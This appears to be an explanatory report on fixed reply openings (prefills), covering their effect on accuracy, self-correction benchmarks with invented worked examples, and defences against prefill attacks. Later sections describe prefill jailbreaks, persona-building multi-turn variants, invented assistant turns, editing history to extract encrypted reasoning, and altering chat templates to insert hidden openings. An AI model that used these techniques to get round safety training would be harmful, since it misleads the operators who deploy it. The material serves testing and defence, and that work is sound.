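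The comparison with other first tokens matters more to a deployer. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers supplied the most probable wrong first token from the model's own candidates.

| Question set | No opening | Correct first token | Plausible wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.3% | 86.1% | 51.7% |
| NQ-Open | 35.4% | 58.2% | 27.4% |
| WebQuestions | 38.9% | 53.9% | 30.6% |

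A random token was worse still for most models, lowering accuracy by an average of 22.7 points across all 16. So a fixed opening that contains any part of an answer, such as "Yes" or a default category, will reduce accuracy unless it happens to be right, in which case it will help. A deployer can't easily supply the correct token, because that requires knowing the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters and scored the results, it usually scored its own wrong start higher than the correct one.

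A generic prefix had almost no effect on accuracy. When Sok and colleagues began Llama's replies with "Given the question, my answer is:", accuracy changed by 0.8, 0.7 and −0.7 points on the three sets. They took the idea from Cappelletti and colleagues (2025), who had used such a prefix to improve a model's first-token predictions on multiple-choice questions.

The two results are compatible. A multiple-choice test of this kind reads the model's choice from the first token, which should be a letter such as A or B. A model that tends to begin with a sentence can lose marks even if it would go on to give the right answer, and a prefix that leads straight to the letter fixes this. The test by Sok and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because its prompt already asked for only the exact answer and gave five examples, and its scoring used the whole reply. A prefix that raises a multiple-choice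 score may therefore improve the measurement without making the model better at answering questions, so the gain may not reappear in a product that asks open questions.

Letting the model reason corrects many of the same errors without a hint. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 answers with reasoning to each question that the correct first token had helped it get right, it solved 77% of those questions at least once. That figure overstates what a product would gain, since a user gets one answer and has no answer key to pick the best of 16.

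An early answer can also spoil the explanation that follows it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies and supported the advice with sensible points about distance and effort. One prompt required a fixed answer structure with a slot for the recommended action, and all 42 replies to it were wrong.

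That last result is weaker evidence against answer structures than it looks. The same prompt without the structure gave the wrong answer in 90% of sampled replies, so adding the structure produced only two more errors in every 20, a difference that could be chance. The structure was also given as an instruction, not inserted as the opening of the reply. The study is more useful as a warning that such errors are easy to miss. The explanations were fluent and each point in them was reasonable, so a reviewer who didn't check the conclusion would pass them.

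Jo also nearly published an error caused by the length limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, replies with reasoning seemed to be wrong less often, in 45% to 95% of cases depending on the prompt, but many of them had stopped before giving any answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they were wrong in 85% to 100% of cases, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

### Comparing two openings on 500 questions

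Suppose a deployer now uses opening A and is considering opening B. The tester puts the same 500 questions to the model once with each, keeping the prompt, settings and length limit the same. A is right on 390 questions (78%) and B on 410 (82%). The invented results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 375 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 75 |

On 450 questions the two openings had the same result, so those questions cannot favour either. The comparison rests on the other 50, where B corrected 35 of A's errors and broke 15 of its correct answers. If b is the number that only A got right, c the number that only B got right and n the number of questions, then:

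difference = (c − b) / n = (35 − 15) / 500 = 4.0 points

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n = √(50 − 0.8) / 500 = 1.4 points

95% confidence interval = 4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.4 = about 1.3 to 6.7 points

B is probably better, though the true gain could be anywhere from one point to almost seven. McNemar's test, which Sok and colleagues used on their own corrected and broken answers, also supports this. If the openings were equally good, each of the 50 questions would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than 1% of the time.

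A tester who kept only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The interval would then run from about −1 to 9 points, so the tester could not rule out that B was worse. Saving the result for every question takes no extra effort and narrows the interval by almost half.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose B before seeing these results. If B was the best of 20 openings on the same 500 questions, part of its lead is luck, and the tester needs to score it again on new questions. Wang and colleagues used 30 training problems to choose an opening and MATH-500 to score it. Sampling also adds noise, which the tester can reduce by running each question several times per opening and averaging the results for each question. The interval should then be computed from the 500 differences between those averages. Treating 500 questions with ten tries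 each as 5,000 separate questions would make the interval far too narrow.

For an opening that only sets the format, the lower end of the interval matters most because it shows how much the format might reduce accuracy. If a curly brace corrected 8 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, the estimated loss would be 0.8 points, but the interval would run from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 1.0. A deployer who can accept a loss of three points could adopt the brace on that evidence, but one who can accept a loss of only one point would need to test it on more questions.

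## Testing whether a model recovers from a wrong start

An opening that contains part of an answer will sometimes be wrong, and the model will either correct the mistake or build on it. Some products use such openings to save time, despite this risk. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes the first words of a reply and a larger model in the cloud continues from them. When the small model makes a mistake, the larger one has to correct it partway through the reply.

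*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the term "mid-generation self-correction" for a model fixing an error while continuing the same text, without being asked to review it. A model may do this badly even if it reviews finished work well, so a deployer has to test it separately.

### The same error in two places

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the problem. They called it hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise have avoided. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. Yet ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%.

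A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply prefilled with the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model objected and answered 2 when the 3 came from the user, but ended the reply without correcting the 3 when it was prefilled.

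The self-correction blind spot is the share of correction ability that the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own reply) / P(correct | error in user's message)

Here "correct" means the model reaches the right final answer. Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if the model never reaches that answer when the error comes from the user. The results below are invented and cover three models, each tested on 200 questions.

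| Model | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75% |
| B | 40 (20%) | 32 (16%) | 1 − 0.16/0.20 = 20% |
| C | 160 (80%) | 168 (84%) | 1 − 0.84/0.80 = −5% |

Model A loses three quarters of its ability to correct the error. Model B has a much smaller blind spot, but it is the worse model to deploy because it gets fewer answers right in both versions. Model C does slightly better with the error in its own reply, which makes its blind spot negative. The ratio helps with diagnosis, but a tester should always report the two accuracies with it.

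### Results without a reasoning stage

Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has wrong answers to 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 solutions to harder problems, with mistakes that language models had made themselves. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning stage or ran with it switched off. The table gives their average accuracy, including a third condition in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

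| Errors | In user's message | In own reply | In own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Correction rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning off corrected 0.4%. Two closed models whose APIs accepted a prefill also had a blind spot, which averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but 42.7% of those in its own reply.

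Part of this gap may come from where the error appears rather than who made it. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning. When it is in the model's own reply, the text may already look finished, so ending there is a natural continuation. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the role and position of the error together, so their effects can't be separated.

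*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) provides some evidence that models are more likely to flag a claim as wrong when it is presented as someone else's work. Repeating the claim within the model's own text helped less, as did telling the model to distrust itself. The study had only 30 trials per setting, and models that already flagged most errors gained little.

### What "Wait" and a little training can repair

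Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. "Wait" prevents the model from ending its reply immediately and makes an objection the likely next step. The large gain shows that the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't start to.

Qwen3-32B shows this especially clearly because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, its accuracy averaged 4.5% over the three sets when its own reply contained an error. Adding "Wait" raised the average to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on.

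Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example replies rarely include a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, though part of the difference is because reasoning text is much longer.

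A training experiment gives stronger support. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new facts.

The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because the ratio also falls when the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. This happened on two sets, where the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8% (trivial questions) and from 65.2% to 55.6% (school mathematics). But most of the improvement is real. When the error was in the model's own reply, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics.

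Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the reply. Shifting Llama's activations towards the user-error side raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

Every reply in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show what would happen to correct replies if a deployer added "Wait" to every reply. Asking a model to review its answers can make them worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, self-correction by five models without a reasoning stage improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct.

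### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

An inserted error may be easier to catch than one the model makes itself, because a model's own mistakes are ones it found plausible. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the school mathematics mistakes, and many of the tested models would never have made them. Tsui therefore warns that 64.5% describes results on this test and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

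To test recovery from natural errors, Tsui collected mathematical and factual mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. This selection makes accuracy zero when the error is in the model's own reply, so the formula would always give 100%. Tsui instead put each mistake in a user's message and counted how often the same model then reached the right answer. The models did so for 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the test.

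Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on the share of uncorrected errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. The samples are small (76 to 274 errors each), and the range of uncertainty around one result extends almost to zero. A new attempt can also be correct by luck, even if the model hasn't detected the mistake.

The gap between these figures and the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found probably has several causes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much larger models, and identifying a false claim is easier than solving the problem it came from. A good model's remaining errors may also be unusually hard to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own.

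Inserted errors like those in Tsui's benchmark are the relevant case for someone choosing a fixed opening, though, because the model doesn't write that opening. The objection is stronger when the 64.5% figure is used to describe ordinary replies, in which the model writes every word.

### Wrong first steps in reasoning models

Tsui found that the blind spot was small or negative in reasoning models, which learn from text full of corrections. But a small blind spot doesn't mean that a model recovers from most errors. A smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a blind spot close to zero, yet it solved only about half of the harder problems (49.1% with the error in the user's message and 48.9% with the error in its own reply).

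*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a model's final answer depends on the first step of its reasoning. The researchers had two models write 64 solutions to each of 60 competition problems, and defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. To judge that step, they ended the reasoning right after it and checked the answer the model then gave. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, final accuracy was about 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer.

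Question difficulty could explain that fall even if the first step had no influence, because a question the model finds hard tends to produce both a bad first step and a bad final answer. Liao and colleagues partly addressed this by dropping questions the model always or never solved and splitting the rest into three levels of difficulty. The fall was 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest. But difficulty still varies within each group, so it probably still explains some of the fall.

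*Reliability Scales Inversely (2026)* examines the same problem in factual writing. It measures how many times more often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim than follows a supported one. This ratio grew from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. Because a model that lacks information about a topic will get many claims wrong in a row, the paper repeats the calculation using only replies that contain both supported and unsupported claims. The ratio then ranged from 1.08 to 1.71, and this restriction removed more than half of the apparent snowballing in the largest model.

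Forcing the first step controls for question difficulty, because only the prefix changes. Liao and colleagues took the summary from a correct solution, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step. To make a wrong version, they changed the correct value by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Correct first step | Wrong first step |
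|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

So a wrong start reduces accuracy, but the size of the gap is harder to apply to real openings because the correct version contained nearly a full solution and must have raised accuracy above its normal level. Without a run that had no inserted step, nobody can tell how much of the first model's 66-point gap arose because the wrong step lowered accuracy rather than because the correct one raised it. The researchers also built a benchmark of questions with faulty first steps. On it, the accuracy of eight reasoning models fell by at most 11.4%, so the effect evidently depends a great deal on what the wrong step contains.

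### Unhelpful thoughts in the reasoning stage

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. They inserted four kinds of text at the start of the reasoning stage: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. They also ran the models without inserted text.

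When the researchers asked the models to judge such text, most could tell that the rambling and the unrelated reasoning were unhelpful. The larger models identified the unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. Yet every kind of text reduced accuracy when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Larger models did not recover better. When the inserted text was the first tenth of an unrelated piece of reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued with the unrelated problem. In 29 of the 30, it re-examined its work at least once, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem.

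This explains why adding "Wait" helps less here than in Tsui's tests. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text. When that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, the addition raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to at most about half its normal level. Instructing the model in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

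Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, found even less benefit. They took reasoning models' failed solutions, cut them off at various points, inserted a word or an instruction, and let the model continue within the original length limit. "Wait" did about as well as "turtle", and neither did much better than no insertion. The same words worked much better when the researchers ended the model's turn and sent them as a new user message.

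These models already write "Wait" often, so adding another is unlikely to change much. Tsui's models rarely wrote it, and many of their replies would have ended at the error. The two results are therefore consistent. Adding "Wait" can start a correction in a model that would otherwise stop, but it doesn't identify the error for a model that is already rechecking its work.

Jeon and colleagues turned the new-message approach into a correction method. A small trained component flags solutions that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut them. The model then receives a short request to solve the problem concisely. Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics tests rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Some of that gain comes from finishing within the length limit, which many of the original solutions had reached. When the researchers doubled the limit, the method's lead over the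 best competing method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

### Going back before the error

Failed solutions often begin with valid steps. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the valid and invalid steps in solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning occurred in the first 30% of the solution. The researchers then sampled new continuations from the last valid step. In over 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer.

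In those cases, the model could solve the problem from the retained text and had made its original error by chance. But the retained text ended before the error, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can recover from an error already in the text. The experiment also counts a case as a success if any of several continuations is right.

Keeping more of a failed solution makes recovery harder. Jeon and colleagues cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they plot, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. A deployer retrying a bad reply should therefore discard more than its last sentence. If the fixed opening contains the error, every retry that keeps the opening starts from that error.

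Training can also improve recovery. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved. For each problem, they found one of the model's rare failures and kept the beginning, cutting it at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right answer from that beginning. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty. The test used 131 other problems, each with the first 30% of a solution.

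| Model | No prefix | Start of a wrong solution | Start of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |

With the wrong beginning, the original model lost 12.0 points and the model trained on failed beginnings lost 6.5. The model trained on medium-difficulty problems lost 16.9, although without a prefix it was about as accurate as the model trained on failed beginnings, so the better recovery did not come from general skill. The model trained on failed beginnings also gained less from a correct beginning, 12.1 points compared with 20.0 for the original, apparently because it had learned to rely less on any beginning.

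Each model continued its own failed solutions, so the wrong beginnings differed between models. The experiment also covers only one small model and one subject. Training a model to turn back from a harmful opening uses a similar idea and is covered with the other defences.

### A recovery test for a deployer

The tester starts with questions that have known answers and that the model reliably solves without interference. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used 600 problems that all nine of its models had solved. If a model then fails after an error is inserted, it is unlikely to be because the question was too hard.

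For each question, the tester takes one of the model's correct replies, changes one step to make it wrong, cuts the text right after the change and has the model continue. The tester should repeat this with cuts at several points, such as after the first sentence, a third of the way through and two thirds through. If the product has a reasoning stage, the tester should run errors there separately from errors in the visible answer. If a smaller model writes the product's openings, the test should also include real mistakes by that model.

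Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of fault into the reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors lowered small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and larger models' accuracy by much less. Unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%, while mistakes in converting units still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. A test with only arithmetic errors could therefore make a large model look safer than it is.

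Every wrong prefix needs a matching correct one, cut at the same place and identical except for the changed step. This control shows whether the cut itself causes problems and how often the model "corrects" something that was right. A change of style alone can also impair recovery, as the study of nine reasoning models found. A run with no prefix measures the model's normal accuracy, a baseline that Liao and colleagues lacked.

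The tester should also ask the model to answer from the question alone, without reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that if a model does about as well this way, a high score after an inserted error may only mean that it ignored the reasoning. Such a model may still be misled by other inserted errors. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five small models on spotting anachronisms, a task on which reasoning added little accuracy for most of them. Inserting misleading reasoning still reversed more than half of the answers that each model had originally got right.

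Tests should score accuracy and explicit correction separately. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right final answer without correcting an error inserted into their reasoning. If the error is in the visible opening, the user reads a false statement followed by an answer that contradicts it. A model can also point out the error but fail to fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%.

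The scorer must see the opening in this test, unlike in the refusal test, where it should not, because it has to judge whether the reply withdraws the inserted claim. Counting words such as "Wait" cannot replace that judgment, because a reply can recheck itself and still fail, as in the 29 failures with pointless rechecks. Replies that hit the length limit need a separate count.

Suppose the test uses 300 questions and gives these invented results:

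| Prefix | Right answer | Says the prefix is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – |
| First sentence, correct | 95% | 2% |
| First sentence, wrong | 82% | 60% |
| First third, correct | 95% | 4% |
| First third, wrong | 60% | 35% |
| First two thirds, correct | 97% | 5% |
| First two thirds, wrong | 31% | 18% |

An error in the first sentence lowers accuracy by 13 points, and an error a third of the way through lowers it by 35. In the second case, the model reaches the right answer in 60% of replies but points out an error in only 35%. At least 25% of these replies therefore reach the right answer without telling the reader that the earlier statement was false. The model also objects to 2% to 5% of correct prefixes. Measuring this rate again with a repair such as "Wait" would show whether the repair makes false alarms more common.

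With 300 questions, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 6 points in either direction, compared with about 18 points for the 30 trials per setting in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. Each wrong prefix has a matching correct one, so the tester can use the same paired comparison as when comparing two openings.

The acceptable rate of silent repair depends on the product. By default, the system with the small opening model corrects errors explicitly, with a sentence that begins with "Correction:" followed by the full answer. It also offers a smoother mode, in which the larger model changes direction in at most twelve words, and a humorous mode. Its designers recommend explicit correction where the stakes are high. If recovery is poor at every depth, a deployer can also remove the factual claim from the opening and let the model state it instead.

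## Restricting who can write the opening

The simplest defence against prefill attacks requires no change to the model. The API checks the role of the last message in each request and, if it is an assistant message, returns an error without running the model. Every other request ends with input from the user's side, so the model generates the first tokens of its reply itself.

This check needs very little code, but it blocks legitimate uses. It protects a model only if whoever runs the model applies it.

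### How Anthropic withdrew prefilling

In late 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling to its customers, telling them that "a little prefilling goes a long way", but prefilling was already unsupported with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that the company released a replacement for the most common use of prefills before it began dropping support for them. Structured outputs, which make a reply follow a data format that the customer defines, entered beta on November 14, 2025 and left it on January 29, 2026. On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which does not accept prefills. Sonnet 4.6, released the same month, does not accept them either, and the smaller Haiku line stopped accepting them with Haiku 5.5 in October.

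Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives one reason for the change: the company's models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need a prefill. This explanation does not mention attacks. OpenAI has been more direct about the risk. Do, the Trend Micro developer, quotes one of its engineers, who turned down a request for the feature because it "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

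Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models as still accepting a prefill. This group is shrinking, since Anthropic has scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own API on November 30, 2026. But retired models can remain available elsewhere. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock still offer Sonnet 4, which is no longer on Anthropic's API.

### The same model on different services

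Hosts differ in who they let write the opening, and some apply different restrictions to different models. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with tests and reports by outsiders from 2026, so the entries for other companies may have changed since.

| Service | Request ending in a partial assistant message | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, Claude 4.6 and later | Rejected | Anthropic |
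| Anthropic's API, Haiku 4.5 and older models | Accepted | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's API | Not offered | Do, quoting an OpenAI engineer |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Accepted | Do |
| Google's Vertex AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepted | Do |
| Google's Vertex AI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejected | Do |
| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | Rejected | Do |
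| Ollama, vLLM and TGI (software for running open models) | Accepted by default | Do |

Do lists Bedrock as a service that blocks prefills, but Bedrock did not block them for every model. In *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a developer describes prefill code that worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock, failed after a switch to Sonnet 4.6, and worked again after a switch back.

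In Do's test, the attacks' success depended heavily on the service. Do used 14 attack variants to try to obtain malicious code or the system prompt, with 420 attempts per model. Do reports testing 11 models, but the published results cover ten. For three of these, the service rejected every request before it reached the model. Against the other seven, the attacks succeeded in between 0.5% (GPT-4o-mini) and 15.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of attempts.

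Llama-3.1-8B was one of the three models with a rate of zero, because Do accessed it through Bedrock. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the same model themselves, an affirmative opening succeeded on 77% of a different set of requests. The zero is therefore a result of Bedrock's request check and isn't evidence about Llama itself. A deployer who moves the model to their own server loses that protection, even if the weights stay the same.

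The rates for the seven other models are harder to interpret. Do reports no runs without a prefill, so some successes might have occurred without one. The most effective variants also built up a false persona over several turns, including an invented assistant message that agreed to cooperate, before adding the opening.

A service can also accept a final assistant message but treat it as a finished turn and start a new reply, so the model still chooses its first tokens. This may have happened with GPT-4o on Azure. In an example from Do, the inserted text had already opened a JSON object, but the reply opened another one with a different field name. A tester can check for this by sending half of a harmless sentence and seeing whether the reply continues from the next word.

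Error messages don't always show which company is blocking a request. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* (cormierjohn), a customer of the data company Databricks asked why its service rejected a prefill for Claude Opus 4.7. A Databricks employee blamed the company's own proxy and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic. That would not have helped, because Anthropic also rejects prefills for this model, with an error message that has the same wording.

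### What replaces each use

Anthropic's advice depends on what the prefill was for. The right-hand column adds what the customer gives up.

| Purpose of the prefill | Replacement | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Force a format such as JSON | Structured outputs | The option of asking for JSON without defining its fields |
| Choose one of several labels | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels | Little, if the labels are known in advance |
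| Skip an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with code to remove any introduction that still appears | Certainty about the first words |
| Avoid a needless refusal | Clearer instructions in the user's message | The power to override the model's choice |
| Continue a reply that broke off | A user message that quotes the end of the reply, or a new attempt | An exact join |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, or a tool that supplies it | Little |

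Structured outputs apply the customer's schema (a formal description of the fields) to the whole reply, but the schema has to be complete. An opening brace fixes only the first character, so the model can still break the format later. The developer on Bedrock tried to use structured outputs to require a JSON object without naming any fields. The first version produced an error, and a corrected version returned only an empty object. A plain instruction in the system prompt did produce the right format, but the developer advises adding code to handle replies that don't follow it.

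Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs on Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, so they have to rely on instructions. Developers could once also control how a reply begins by forcing Claude to call a particular tool, but Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject that setting. Developers can still ensure that any call matches the tool's schema, but the model may answer without calling a tool.

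Of the uses of prefill, continuing an interrupted reply has the weakest replacement. A prefill let the model resume at the next token. When the user's message quotes the partial reply instead, the model begins a new reply and may repeat or rephrase the last few words, so the product has to join the two pieces. The Databricks employee who suggested the same workaround called it imperfect. Anthropic recommends resending the original request when a delay does no harm.

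### Requests that end with the assistant by accident

Several reports from 2026 show that rejecting requests that end in an assistant message affects normal use, because some software ends its message list that way even when nobody intends to steer the reply. Do recommends that every deployer reject such requests and expects no effect on normal use.

In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes sessions with Claude 4.6 models that ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. One session used 130 credits before it failed and returned nothing useful. The user suspects that the tool put an assistant message last when it assembled the conversation history.

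One of the two common ways developers avoid the error is to delete the final assistant message. Cormierjohn, who runs a small proxy that does this, warns that the deletion silently worsens the output of any program that relied on the prefill. The Databricks employee recommends logging every deletion to find which programs are affected.

The other is to add a closing user message. Agno added this as an automatic step in its software for building AI agents (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). The partial text stays in the conversation as an earlier turn. The template marks that turn as finished, adds the user's message and opens a new assistant turn, so the model can still read the partial text but is no longer in the middle of writing it. This keeps agents running, but a program that expected the rest of a JSON object will receive a fresh reply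 instead.

### Research that depends on prefilling

Outside researchers lose a method that much of the evidence on openings depends on. Nobody outside Anthropic can use the public API to repeat Tsui's recovery test or Li and colleagues' refusal test on Claude 4.6 or later. Anthropic lets researchers apply for access to some retired models, which helps with older results but not current ones.

Anthropic still uses the technique in its own testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which one model investigates another and can write a partial reply for it to complete. Anthropic found this modestly useful for getting the target model to describe itself. The model that scores the audit is told that behaviour involving partial replies is not an opportunity for real misuse, because the public cannot supply them, and that it should not count towards many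 of the scores.

That makes the scores a better guide to what a customer can do through the API, but a poorer guide to what would happen if someone stole the weights or a host re-enabled the feature. A developer could publish scores with and without the restriction.

### Invented turns and edited history

An API that rejects a final assistant message still lets users supply the earlier turns, including assistant messages that the model never produced. Anthropic explicitly continues to allow this, which has good uses such as giving the model examples of the replies it should write. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic treats partial replies as the more powerful technique, but it also measures how the model behaves after harmful assistant turns that it didn't write.

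A deployer can prevent its own users from writing the start of a reply. Its server stores the conversation, accepts only the newest user message from the user's device and rebuilds the history from the stored copy. If the product needs a fixed opening, the server then adds it.

Later in 2026, Anthropic also restricted edits to the text that precedes Claude's reasoning. The API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can build on it. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help article, explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, the tools and all messages before each block match those that produced the reasoning. If they don't, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the block and lets the model answer without it.

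For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, it applies to every account. OpenRouter describes enforcement of the Fable 5.1 check through its service as conditional, so the check may not apply on every route.

Anthropic does give a security reason here. A user who edited the part of the conversation that comes before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic wants to prevent competitors from collecting that reasoning on a large scale to train their own models, which is known as distillation.

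The check protects the reasoning but still lets customers write assistant messages. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells customers who use several companies' models to add another model's turn to the end of the conversation as ordinary text, which keeps Claude's earlier reasoning valid. If a conversation has no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to compare. The restriction therefore makes it harder to rewrite the history around genuine reasoning, but someone can still invent a history from scratch.

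### Open weights and altered templates

These rules can't stop a person who runs an open model from writing any opening, because that person controls the token sequence. The tests on 50 open models described earlier measured how often this works. A company that hosts an open model for others can still protect its service by adding the check itself. If it also offers a plain completion interface, it has to restrict that too, because the caller writes the entire sequence there.

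Someone could also insert an opening by altering the template, which runs after the API has checked the message list. The template can read every message and add text at any position, either always or only under certain conditions. For example, an altered template could insert an opening whenever a conversation mentions a particular company. The inserted words would not appear in the request, and usually not in the returned text either.

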